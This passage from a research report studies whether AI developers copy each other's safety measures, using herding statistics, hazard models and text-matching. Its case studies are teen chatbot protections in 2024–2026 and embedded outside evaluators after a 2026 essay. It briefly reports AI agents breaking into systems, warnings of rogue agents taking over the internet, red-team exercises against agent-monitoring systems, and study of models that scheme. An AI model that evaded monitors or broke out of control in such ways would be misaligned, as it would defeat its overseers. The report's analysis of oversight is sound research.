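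The average level of herding was 0.027. If managers overall were equally likely to buy or sell, this would mean that 52.7 per cent of them were on one side of the market in a typical share and 47.3 per cent on the other. Herding was greater in the smallest companies' shares (0.061) than in the largest companies' (0.016).

For safety responses, B would be the number of developers that adopted a given response and S the number that could have adopted it but did not. If five of seven developers adopt a response when the average adoption rate is 35 per cent, the first term is 0.364, AF is 0.149 and H is 0.215. H varies a lot by chance, so a single result means little and a researcher would have to average H over many responses.

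Even a reliable average would not show that developers copied one another. Lakonishok and colleagues counted it as herding when managers reacted separately to the same news, so H has the same weakness as the return-dispersion tests. H can also miss copying. If an incident led developers to copy one another on every safety measure at once, p would rise along with each measure's adoption rate, and H would stay near zero. Romano notes that H counts traders regardless of how much they trade. Similarly, a developer that made a token change would count as much as one that rebuilt its test systems.

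Small groups create a further difficulty. Frey, Herbst and Walter (2014), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Herding*, showed that H is a valid test of whether clustering exists but understates its size when few people are choosing. Suppose that seven developers adopt half of all measures with a probability of 65 per cent and the other half with a probability of 35 per cent. The overall rate is 50 per cent, so the true size of the clustering is 15 percentage points, but H would average only about 4. Frey and colleagues propose using the squared difference instead:

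H₂ = [(B − np)² − np(1 − p)] / [n(n − 1)],

where n is B + S. The researcher averages H₂ over all the measures and takes the square root. In the example, H₂ averages 0.0225, and its square root is the correct 0.15. Precision would still be poor. With 20 unrelated measures, an estimate of 15 points would have a margin of error stretching from zero to about 23. Differences between developers would also hide some of the clustering. If some developers adopt nearly everything and others nearly nothing, the number of adopters varies less from one measure to the next than it would if they were all alike.

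With a few dozen comparable measures, then, a researcher could perhaps show that AI developers' choices cluster. The cause would still be unknown.

### Models that use the dates

The order and spacing of adoptions contain information that H leaves out. A *hazard model*, whose name has nothing to do with the hazards that safeguards address, estimates how likely a developer is to adopt a measure in the next week if it has not done so already. One version is

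rate = r × exp(aE + bI + cA).

In this formula, r is the ordinary weekly rate and E is the developer's exposure. I is 1 after the incident and 0 before it, and A is the number of rivals that have visibly adopted the measure. The coefficients a, b and c show how strongly E, I and A affect the rate, and copying would make c positive.

The separate terms for the incident and for earlier adopters solve the reflection problem only if the two do not always rise together. Suppose developers ordinarily adopt a safety response at a rate of 2 per cent a week, an incident triples that rate, and each earlier adopter multiplies it by 1.5. After an incident and two adoptions, the rate is 13.5 per cent. It would also be 13.5 per cent if nobody copied and the incident's own effect grew from 3 to 6.75 times the ordinary rate as developers finished their internal reviews. To tell these explanations apart,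 a researcher would need incidents after which no developer acted first, as well as adoptions that did not follow an incident.

The number of developers is a tighter limit, because twelve developers can supply at most twelve first adoptions of a measure. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about ten events for each effect it estimates, so this model, which estimates three, needs about 30. Pooling several measures would supply more events, but it would require assuming that developers copy all of them equally readily.

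A *self-exciting process*, or Hawkes process, treats each event as something that can trigger others. The rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ αe^(−δ(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the background rate and the sum covers all earlier events. An event at time tᵢ raises the rate by α at first, and the increase fades at a speed set by δ. On average, each event directly triggers α/δ others. If that ratio is 0.5, three adoptions that an incident caused directly would grow to 3/(1 − 0.5), or six. An incident that caused six adoptions directly would give the same total, as in Manski's model.

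If the researcher assumes a constant background rate, the model will count any burst of events caused by a regulator or a piece of news as contagion. The study of car recalls used a similar model, which implied far more following than a separate check supported, even with thousands of recalls in the data. The method suits adoptions less well than recalls, because a carmaker can announce many recalls but a developer normally adopts a given safeguard only once. It might suit incident disclosures better once developers have made several hundred.

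### Inferring what people privately knew

In *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2012; journal version 2014), Cipriani and Guarino tried to estimate herding itself instead of clustering. They began with a theory of why a trader might go against private evidence. In this theory, an event changes a share's value on some days, and some traders receive imperfect information about it. The dealer who sets the price doesn't know whether an event has happened, so after a run of purchases the dealer raises the price by less than the informed traders raise their own estimates. A trader with slightly bad news may then still think the share is cheap and buy it.

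The researchers could not see traders' private information, but their theory gives a probability for every possible sequence of purchases, sales and pauses. They looked for the parameter values that made the actual sequence most likely. The order matters because ten purchases in a row can start herding, while ten scattered through the day may not.

They applied the method to trading in one company, Ashland, during 1995 and estimated that informed traders' evidence pointed the wrong way about 40 per cent of the time. On days with an event, an average of 2 per cent of informed traders bought against their own evidence and 4 per cent sold against it. Herding was concentrated on certain days. More than a tenth of informed traders herded into buying on 7 per cent of the days with an event, and into selling on 11 per cent.

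This is the most ambitious of the statistical methods, and the least suitable for AI developers. Cipriani and Guarino had 252 trading days with about 149 decisions in each, or more than 37,000 decisions. A dozen developers deciding on 30 measures would provide 360. Safety measures also have no dealer or price, so a researcher would need a different theory, and the estimates would be only as good as that theory. Cipriani and Guarino's model also could not have revealed a full cascade, because the dealer in it always learns something from each trade, which allows herding but rules out a full cascade.

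### Copied wording

Text can be informative even when there are only two developers, because a single policy contains thousands of words. Researchers who trace copied legislation often use *local alignment*, a method biologists developed to find similar stretches in DNA and proteins. The method finds the best-matching passages in two documents by adding points for matching words and subtracting them for words it has to skip or substitute.

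The similar phrases in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, "basic technical backgrounds" and "a basic relevant technical background", show why local alignment is useful. A program that looked only for identical runs of three words would find none, even if it treated singular and plural as the same. Local alignment gives the phrases 5 points out of a possible 6 if each matching word earns two points and each skipped word loses one.

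A short match like this could still arise by chance, so researchers give more weight to long or unusual passages than to stock phrases. They must also look for a common source. American state legislators sometimes copy model bills written by advocacy groups, so two states can pass nearly identical laws without either having looked at the other's. METR's proposal could have been a common source for safety frameworks. A shared passage is much better evidence that one developer copied the other if it doesn't appear in any proposal, regulation or standard that both could have used.

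Even then, the researcher has shown only that someone copied the words. A developer that has already decided on a safeguard may borrow a rival's description of it to save time.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Adoption dates are so ambiguous that a few well-chosen cases may be more useful than a large statistical model. Developers with little exposure to the hazard are good cases to start with, for the reason given in Manski's model. Suppose a company that offers only a chatbot adopts a rival's controls against escaping agents. The researcher should judge the company's exposure from what it was selling and testing before the incident, and check whether it was about to launch an agent.

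A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared sensible passage, because independent writers often make the same sensible choices. Suppose that a developer's policy misstates a technical standard. A rival that copied the passage might repeat the mistake half the time, while one writing independently might make it one time in 200. Finding the mistake in the rival's policy would multiply the odds of copying by 0.5/0.005, or 100. A sensible sentence that every copier and half of all independent writers would include would only double the odds. But developers can also share a mistake because it came from the same source, as with the faulty internet access in Irregular's tests.

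Developers whose own tests came out against a safeguard offer a more direct comparison. Suppose ten developers decide after the first two have adopted it, and three of the ten have negative test results. If developers react separately and their own tests are decisive, those three should decline, whereas in a cascade they should adopt along with everyone else. A handful of developers could be enough to detect copying if the researcher knows what their tests showed before they decided. The comparison fails when an incident is so alarming that a developer would adopt the safeguard after a negative test even with no rivals to copy.

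#### When the leader changes its mind

When a leader drops a safety measure, followers' responses can help show whether and why they copied it, but only if the researcher knows why the leader dropped it. If new evidence shows that the hazard was never real, followers will drop the measure too, whether or not they originally copied it. But the leader may drop it for a reason that applies only to itself, such as a failed contract with a supplier. If everyone knows this, a follower that had been learning from the leader has learned nothing new about the hazard and should keep the measure. If it drops the measure anyway, it was probably following the leader to protect its reputation or stay competitive.

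To detect learning from a leader, a researcher needs a case in which the leader reversed a policy for a reason that applied only to it and that its rivals didn't know at the time. Rivals might then take the reversal as a sign that the hazard was less serious than they had thought. Such cases are probably rare. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause would be a poor test, because the reason it gave was competition, which affects every developer.

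#### Asking, and experimenting

Besides patterns of behaviour, Manski lists two other sources of evidence on social influence: what people say about their reasons, and controlled experiments.

Developers' public explanations are useful but selective. A company may prefer to credit its own research, or it may mention its rivals to make a restriction look normal. Internal records from before a decision are better evidence. If a memo proposed a safeguard in May and a rival announced the same one in July, the idea did not come from the announcement, although the announcement may have persuaded managers to approve it. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such records, but only years later and only on the matters in dispute. Staff who expect a lawsuit may also choose their words carefully.

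An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, could collect better evidence. Before each decision, the evaluator could ask the people responsible what they would do if no rival had acted, and write down their answers. This question is closer to the definition of copying than any statistical measure is. The answers would still be guesses about a hypothetical situation, and the evaluator could publish them only with the developer's agreement.

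An experiment would test for copying more directly. Suppose an organisation that shares safety information knows of a measure that one developer has adopted but not announced. With that developer's permission, it could tell six of twelve other developers, chosen at random, immediately and the remaining six two months later. Both groups would have seen the same incidents, so a difference in adoption during those two months would come from learning about the rival's choice. To isolate copying, the organisation would have to reveal the choice without the evidence behind it.

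Even this experiment would detect only a large effect. If five of the six early developers adopted the measure and only one of the others did, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 4 per cent of the time. If four early developers and one of the others adopted it, the figure would be 12 per cent. Withholding news of an urgent danger would also be wrong, so the experiment would suit minor improvements better than emergency measures.

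### What would show a cascade

A cascade is harder to establish than copying. The clearest sign would be a developer adopting a safeguard because its rivals had, even though its own test was negative, its staff believed the result, and they would have declined the safeguard based on that test alone.

If the staff had decided that the test was broken, they had no contrary evidence to ignore. If they would have adopted the safeguard anyway, they were not copying. Their reason for following the other companies also matters. The minutes would suggest a cascade if they record someone saying that the other companies must know something, and reputational herding if they show that managers feared that theirs would be the only company without the safeguard.

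A developer whose test was positive can also be in a cascade, but its behaviour won't show it. Çelen and Kariv avoided this problem in the laboratory by asking participants to choose a cutoff before they saw their signals. Developers could similarly record, before running a test, which results would lead them to decline a safeguard. Suppose a developer named such a result in June but said in July that no result would lead it to decline. If the only change in between was that two rivals had adopted the safeguard, their choices would have put the developer in a cascade, whatever its test later showed.

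### What the public record contains

Very little of this evidence is public. Incident databases are the obvious place to look, but they were built for a different purpose. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes the design of the AI Incident Database, which is meant to help people who build or deploy AI systems learn from past failures, as aviation does with its accident records. The database began with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, and it groups reports about the same incident under one number.

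The database records the dates of each incident and of each report about it, which helps establish what developers could have known and when. But its original design has no field for when a developer discovered the problem, or for what that developer or its rivals did next. Because the reports come from public sources, the database also over-represents incidents that attracted attention; McGregor treats the number of reports as a rough measure of public interest. Researchers relying on it would therefore find few of the incidents they need for comparison, those that drew little attention. Many entries also have little to do with frontier developers, such as early ones about unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids and a mistranslated greeting that led to an arrest.

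The design allows outside groups to add their own classifications, so someone could add a list of safety responses, each dated and linked by number to the incident that preceded it.

Policy responses are better documented than technical controls. Developers usually date the versions of their safety frameworks, and researchers could use these versions, METR's comparisons and the Midas Project's record of changes to study copied wording. Outsiders can see changes to a company's research computers only if the company describes them, and it usually leaves out the test results that would show why it acted.

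### A study that could be done now

A researcher could still learn something from public records by settling the method before looking at the results, starting with a list of the measures to study. If chance alone gives each measure a 2.6 per cent probability of attracting three or more of the seven developers in a month, a researcher who searches 20 unrelated measures has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster. Writing the list in advance prevents the researcher from presenting that cluster as if it were the only one examined.

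The study should also start from incidents instead of clusters of adoptions, and include every incident above a stated level of severity, even those not followed by a new measure. If serious incidents happen at random about once a month, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one occurred in the month before any given date. A researcher who works backwards from a cluster will therefore usually find an incident that seems to explain it.

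Researchers should record both when each safety measure was announced and when it was implemented. Suppose one developer announces a new monitor in July and another announces a similar one in August. If the second developer had been running its monitor since June, it may have copied the decision to announce, but it did not copy the monitor. When developers give only a month or a quarter, researchers should record the whole range of possible dates and leave the order undecided if the ranges overlap.

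Someone must also judge whether two companies' safety measures are the same. A person who expects one company to follow another may see similarities that aren't there. Two people should therefore judge this independently, using descriptions with the companies' names and the dates removed, and the study should report how often they disagreed.

Researchers can compare developers' responses to an incident with *placebo measures*. One kind is unrelated to the incident, such as a new label for AI-generated images after a break-in by an AI agent. If developers adopt more of these as well, general pressure to look responsible may explain both the related and unrelated measures.

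Copying is easier to detect by comparing the leader's measure with one that addresses the same hazard at a similar cost but that no developer has announced. The incident gives developers a reason to adopt either measure, but they can copy a rival only on the announced one. If five of the other six developers adopt the announced measure and one adopts the alternative, copying becomes a more likely explanation. The number that adopt the alternative is a rough estimate of how many would have adopted the leader's measure because of the incident alone, which was the number missing from the example of the seven developers. The comparison is imperfect, since the leader may have chosen its measure because it was better.

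Finally, the researcher should state in advance what evidence will decide each case. A strict rule might look like this.

| Verdict on an adoption | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Copied | The developer could see a rival's measure before it decided, and either a record from the time shows that it would otherwise have declined, or at least two indirect signs agree, such as low exposure and a distinctive shared error |
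| Not copied | The developer decided before it could have known of any rival's measure, or a record from the time shows that its own evidence was enough |
| Undetermined | Anything else |

Many adoptions will probably be undetermined, and the study should not force them into another category. Manski recommends reporting the range of answers that the data allow before adding assumptions to narrow it, because stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Suppose that of twelve adoptions, two were copied, four were not and six are undetermined. The share of copied adoptions then lies between 2/12 and 8/12, or 17 to 67 per cent. If the researcher had decided beforehand to call copying common only if the whole range was above a third, and uncommon only if the whole range was below a third, these results would support neither claim. If internal records then showed that three of the six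 undetermined adoptions were copied, the bottom of the range would rise to 42 per cent, enough to call copying common.

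## Protections for young users of chatbots, 2025 to 2026

Between late 2024 and late 2026, several companies changed how their chatbots treat teenagers. They often published separate dates for announcing a change and launching it. Outside pressure reached the companies at different times, which makes its effect easier to separate from that of copying a rival.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, was the first of these companies to face a lawsuit over a teenager's death. It is not a frontier developer, but it attracts many of the same young users as OpenAI and Meta. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III (The Jordan Times, *Facing teen suicide suits, Character.AI rolls out safety measures*, 2024). Ten months later, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide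 (*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*).

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues Character.AI | Lawsuit |
| Same day | Character.AI limits sexual conversations with minors | Announced |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Lawsuit |
| December 12, 2024 | Character.AI introduces new safety features for teenagers | Announced |
| 2025 | Google's YouTube restricts accounts that have not verified their age | Launched |
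| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| Late August 2025 | Meta adds rules for its chatbots' conversations with teenagers | Announced |
| September 2, 2025 | OpenAI plans parental controls | Announced |
| September 11, 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into seven companies | Inquiry |
| September 16, 2025 | OpenAI plans age prediction | Announced |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Launched |
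| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, its first law on companion chatbots | Law |
| October 17, 2025 | Meta plans parental controls for AI characters | Announced |
| October 28, 2025 | Two US senators propose barring minors from AI companions | Bill |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s | Announced |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI's ban takes effect | Launched |
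| December 18, 2025 | Anthropic describes its self-harm safeguards and its over-18s rule | Existing measures |
| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI introduces age prediction | Launched |
| January 23, 2026 | Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to AI characters within weeks | Announced |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| August 2026 | Meta settles claims over children's safety on social media for $18 billion | Settlement |
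| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Launched |
| September 10, 2026 | California enacts SB 1119, a stricter chatbot law named after Raine | Law |
| October 14, 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |

The table has no entry for xAI, and its only entry for Google is for YouTube. Most of the comparisons below therefore leave out both companies, though either may have had protections for young chatbot users.

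### Before and after the pressure

Character.AI introduced its first limits on the day of the Florida suit, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It linked to them in a post offering condolences to the family, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The company could hardly have designed and tested the limits in a day, so it had probably started earlier, and the suit may have influenced only the date of the announcement. It released its next set of features days after the Texas suit, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

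OpenAI also acted soon after a lawsuit. On September 2, 2025, it announced parental controls for that month, although eWeek's *OpenAI Will Add Parental Controls to ChatGPT This Month* reported that the company had already been working on safeguards behind the scenes. The FTC, which enforces US consumer-protection law, opened its inquiry nine days later, so the inquiry cannot explain the plan.

OpenAI could have copied parental controls much sooner. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Character.AI added its own in December 2024, yet OpenAI announced no plan for similar controls in the next eight months. If seeing a rival's controls had given OpenAI a 30 per cent chance of following each month, the chance of it going eight months without doing so would have been only 6 per cent. With a 10 per cent monthly chance, it would have been 43 per cent. The delay is therefore evidence against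 quick copying, but it does little to rule out slow copying. OpenAI, as the maker of a general assistant, may also have thought it had little to learn from a site for role-playing with characters.

OpenAI published a plan within days of being sued itself. Legal pressure is the obvious explanation, but the company may also have learned about the hazard from the complaint, which described what ChatGPT had told one of OpenAI's own users.

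Meta's case is different. ConnectSafely knew of no tragic outcome linked to Meta's own AI when it wrote *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* in October 2025. But Meta did have a scandal. According to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, Reuters had obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. Meta was also a target of the FTC's inquiry, which ETCentric's *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry* connects with the parental controls that Meta announced in October.

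### Laws that follow the companies

California's first law, SB 243, explains only some of the measures. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) says that the law requires companies to keep sexual content from minors, remind them that they are talking to an AI, and disclose that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for them. The law also lets families sue. None of the provisions in that summary would have required parental controls or a ban on open-ended chat.

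By 2026, companies and lawmakers were developing protections at the same time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens thirteen days before California's legislature passed SB 1119, but the bill had been before the legislature since at least April. The new law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI's parental controls had included alerts to parents since September 2025.

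OpenAI had not always welcomed such laws. In October 2025 the California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) accused it of opposing one. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI and the child-safety group Common Sense Media merged their competing ballot proposals on the subject. By August OpenAI was supporting SB 1119. In *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026), O’Leary, the company's head of global policy, says that the bill builds on measures OpenAI had supported through its products.

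A law requiring age estimation adds little burden for a company that already estimates its users' ages, but its rivals must spend money to comply. If they now build similar systems, they will be following a rule that OpenAI helped to shape, so the similarity will be poor evidence that they copied OpenAI.

### One harm, several remedies

The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI alleged similar harms, in which a chatbot drew a teenager into a close relationship and then encouraged self-harm or failed to prevent it, but the companies chose different remedies.

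Character.AI went furthest. It first limited open-ended chat for under-18s to two hours a day and then banned it, but still let them make videos and stories with its characters. The ban affected about 10 per cent of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Meta treated its AI characters differently from its general assistant. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced that parents would be able to block some or all of the characters and see what topics their children discussed. Parents would not be able to turn off the assistant (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, before releasing these controls, Meta decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version.

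OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT but added parental controls. The controls described in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) let a parent set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and turn off its memory, voice or image generation. Teenagers' accounts that are linked to a parent's also get less sexual, romantic and violent role-play. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. Meta's October announcement did not include an equivalent alert.

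These choices fit the companies' products. Both companies that cut teenagers off from invented characters offered those characters as a distinct product, and neither Meta nor OpenAI barred teenagers from its general assistant, which many of them use for schoolwork. We would expect this pattern if each company had reacted separately. A company copying its strictest rival would have gone further than Meta and OpenAI did.

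Age prediction is a better candidate for copying, because the companies' methods are similar and the order of events depends on which dates one uses. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it would estimate whether a user was under 18 and apply the teenage settings if it was unsure. It launched the system 126 days later. A month after OpenAI's announcement, Meta described its own age prediction as already in use, even for teenagers who said they were adults. YouTube had been restricting accounts without a verified age since 2025, and Android Authority compared the two systems in the headline *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). OpenAI announced its system before Meta did but launched it after both Meta and YouTube. It may have taken the idea from either company, or all three may have seen that asking users for their age doesn't work.

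### A developer with few young users

Anthropic comes closest to the low-exposure case that can reveal copying. Its terms restrict Claude to adults, and relatively few teenagers report using it directly, according to Common Sense Media. If developers had been copying one another, Anthropic might also have added parental controls. Instead, it kept the age limit and looked for users who broke it.

Anthropic published an account of its safeguards for conversations about suicide and self-harm in December 2025, at about the same time as OpenAI expanded its protections for young users. heise online's *Youth protection* covered the two together, which made them look coordinated. But adults also talk to Claude about suicide, so Anthropic had its own reason for these safeguards. Anthropic was also describing measures it had "taken to date", some of which may have been months old, so the date of the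 account shows when Anthropic chose to discuss them rather than when it introduced them.

### What the companies said about one another

Character.AI presented itself as a leader. It called its ban more "conservative" than its peers' policies and said it wanted to set a "precedent", and its chief executive hoped that the ban "raises the bar for everybody else". The company also said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. These statements show that Character.AI compared itself with its rivals and wanted credit for going further, but they are not evidence that any rival followed.

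Meta's suspension of AI characters came 86 days after Character.AI's announcement and is the closest case to imitation. Meta said it was building a better version, and its update did not mention Character.AI. Meta may have preferred not to credit a rival, but the FTC's inquiry and Meta's own scandal would also explain the suspension.

The companies' wording gives little evidence of copying. OpenAI and Meta both promise "age-appropriate" protections, a stock phrase that either could have written alone. Even long identical passages can come from coordination rather than copying. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' eight complaints against OpenAI contain large identical passages because the states coordinated and used the same lawyers.

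Advisers could have had a similar effect on the companies. OpenAI consulted Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its parental controls. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) also names ConnectSafely, a nonprofit that comments on other companies' products for teenagers.

### Which explanation fits best

Legal pressure explains the timing better than copying does. Character.AI and OpenAI each acted within days of being sued. While only Character.AI was in court, OpenAI went months without following it. By the autumn of 2025, regulators and legislators were pressing the whole industry, and several companies introduced new measures within weeks. The pressure then grew, and by June 2026 Character.AI had settled and courts had refused to give chatbots the legal protection that websites have from liability for what users post (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits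 that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

The common shock of the teenagers' deaths is harder to separate from this pressure because most of the public learned of the deaths through the lawsuits. But if the news alone had been enough, OpenAI already had reason to act in October 2024. Perhaps one death involving a role-playing site looked like a special case, and a second involving a general assistant did not.

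Reputational herding probably contributed as well. J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, counted three posts by OpenAI about teenagers in two weeks, which suggests the company wanted people to notice. A company without parental controls would also have stood out once its main rivals had them. But customers, parents and courts would all have blamed it for the same omission, so it is hard to tell whether a company that added controls was protecting its reputation or trying to avoid lawsuits. The same measure can serve as both publicity and a legal defence. When the eight states sued OpenAI, it replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*.

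Under a strict standard of evidence, none of these measures counts as copied, and most belong in the undetermined category. Age prediction and Meta's suspension of characters are the most plausible cases of copying. Internal records could show whether they were copied, and the lawsuits may eventually reveal OpenAI's. Florida and the eight other states are pursuing similar claims in nine state courts, and OpenAI's internal discussions of teenage safety are directly relevant to those claims.

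### Whether the protections work

OpenAI's age prediction system misclassified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder, which also reported about 100 million underage weekly users. If the rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would receive the adult version. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same error rate, but both articles rely on one report in The Wall Street Journal, so they count as one piece of evidence. OpenAI has continued to adjust the system since.

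ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version, who have to prove their age, for example with a selfie, to leave it. Because most users are adults, even a low error rate affects many of them. If one user in ten were under 18, and the system missed 12 per cent of minors and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of adults, it would place 88 minors and 45 adults in the teenage version for every 1,000 users. About a third of the people in that version would then be adults. OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging more doubtful cases, but it would also misplace more adults.

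Parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager both agree to link their accounts. The teenager can later unlink them, though OpenAI then tells the parent. OpenAI says that its safeguards are "not foolproof". It has not said in its main announcements how many families have linked accounts, or how often an alert reached a parent in time to help. Under the changes announced in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the protections apply automatically to anyone the system identifies as under 18, so they depend on age prediction instead of on a parent.

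Character.AI's earlier limits, introduced in 2024, performed badly, so a rival that had copied them would have copied failed safeguards. In April 2025, four months after the company introduced its separate experience for teenagers, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) still rated the risk to minors as unacceptable. Nolan recounts that journalists found in October that a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter who had told it she was a child.

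The ban that replaced them has risks too. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported a bioethicist's warning that teenagers who lose an AI companion too suddenly may be more likely to harm themselves. A lawyer for several of the families raised a similar concern and asked how Character.AI would check ages without invading users' privacy. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans were already ineffective on social media, and prefers better parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

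Claude did better on one narrow test. Common Sense Media (2026) found that it kept offering help when testers posing as people in crisis tried to change the subject. The group still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support. Staged conversations like these cannot show whether fewer young people come to harm. Finding that out would require comparing teenagers who have these protections with similar teenagers who do not.

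## Outside evaluators and slower development after the incidents of 2026

The companies that changed their chatbots for teenagers rarely credited a rival. On September 12, 2026, by contrast, the leaders of three AI developers publicly endorsed proposals from the head of a fourth, and all three named him. The endorsements came within hours, but the companies took weeks or months to act and sometimes did less than their leaders had promised.

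### Nine hours on a Saturday

According to Berkowitz's timeline, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay arguing that developers should slow down, at 10 a.m. Eastern time. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the whole internet in as little as six months. About an hour later, Elon Musk quoted the essay and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

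Most of Amodei's proposals need cooperation from others. ABC News reported that he wanted the leading developers to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. He also described possible agreements with rival powers such as China, from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. But Anthropic committed to one measure alone, giving outside evaluators lasting access to the company much like an employee's, with offices, badges and laptops. Other developers could copy that measure without waiting for a treaty or a law.

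The essay followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents and, a few days earlier, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI threatened humanity. Elections were seven weeks away, and members of Congress were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. According to Axios, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already broadly agreed on regulation by mid-July, two months before the essay.

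#### What each leader already had reason to think

The essay clearly determined when the three leaders spoke. Whether they copied Amodei's position depends on what they would have said without it.

In an interview with Fortune the day before the essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Unless he had seen a draft, he had decided to put some safety work ahead of growth before Amodei called for it.

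Hassabis may have had private evidence, since Google had known about Gemini's break-ins since late July but did not confirm them until six days after his post. An outsider on September 12 would have seen him as the last of four leaders to join a crowd. If he knew about the break-ins, he also had his own reason to worry.

Musk's earlier position is less clear. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, but Berkowitz reports that he had stayed out of calls for a slowdown from the industry as a whole. If the other leaders therefore regarded him as a sceptic, his endorsement gave them stronger evidence than a habitual supporter's would have. For example, if a habitual supporter of caution would endorse the essay 90 per cent of the time when its warning was right and 80 per cent when it was wrong, that endorsement would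 raise an even chance that the warning is right to only 53 per cent. If a sceptic would endorse it 30 per cent of the time when it was right and 5 per cent when it was wrong, the sceptic's endorsement would raise the same even chance to 86 per cent. But a developer that is behind its rivals also gains if they slow down, so Musk's endorsement may be weaker evidence of danger than this example suggests.

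Amodei's essay also gave reasons, and anyone could read it in about 15 minutes. Followers in a cascade see only what others chose, but a leader persuaded by the essay was learning from its arguments as well as from Amodei's choice. Reputation may have mattered more to Hassabis. By the afternoon, Google DeepMind was the only one of the four biggest developers whose leader had not spoken, and his silence would have become more noticeable with every hour.

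### From a pledge to a working arrangement

Embedded evaluators are the best case for studying copying after the essay, because one developer proposed the measure, Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI, a rival, would follow suit, and both companies have since published terms.

In March 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, to find their weaknesses. In July, it set out what access outsiders might need to investigate misbehaviour by AI agents. In October, it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI may also have been following Anthropic, but the exercises were similar at least partly because the same evaluator worked on both.

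Six days after the essay, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and talk to its staff. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

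On October 15, Anthropic said it had started giving similar access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

On September 22, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally).

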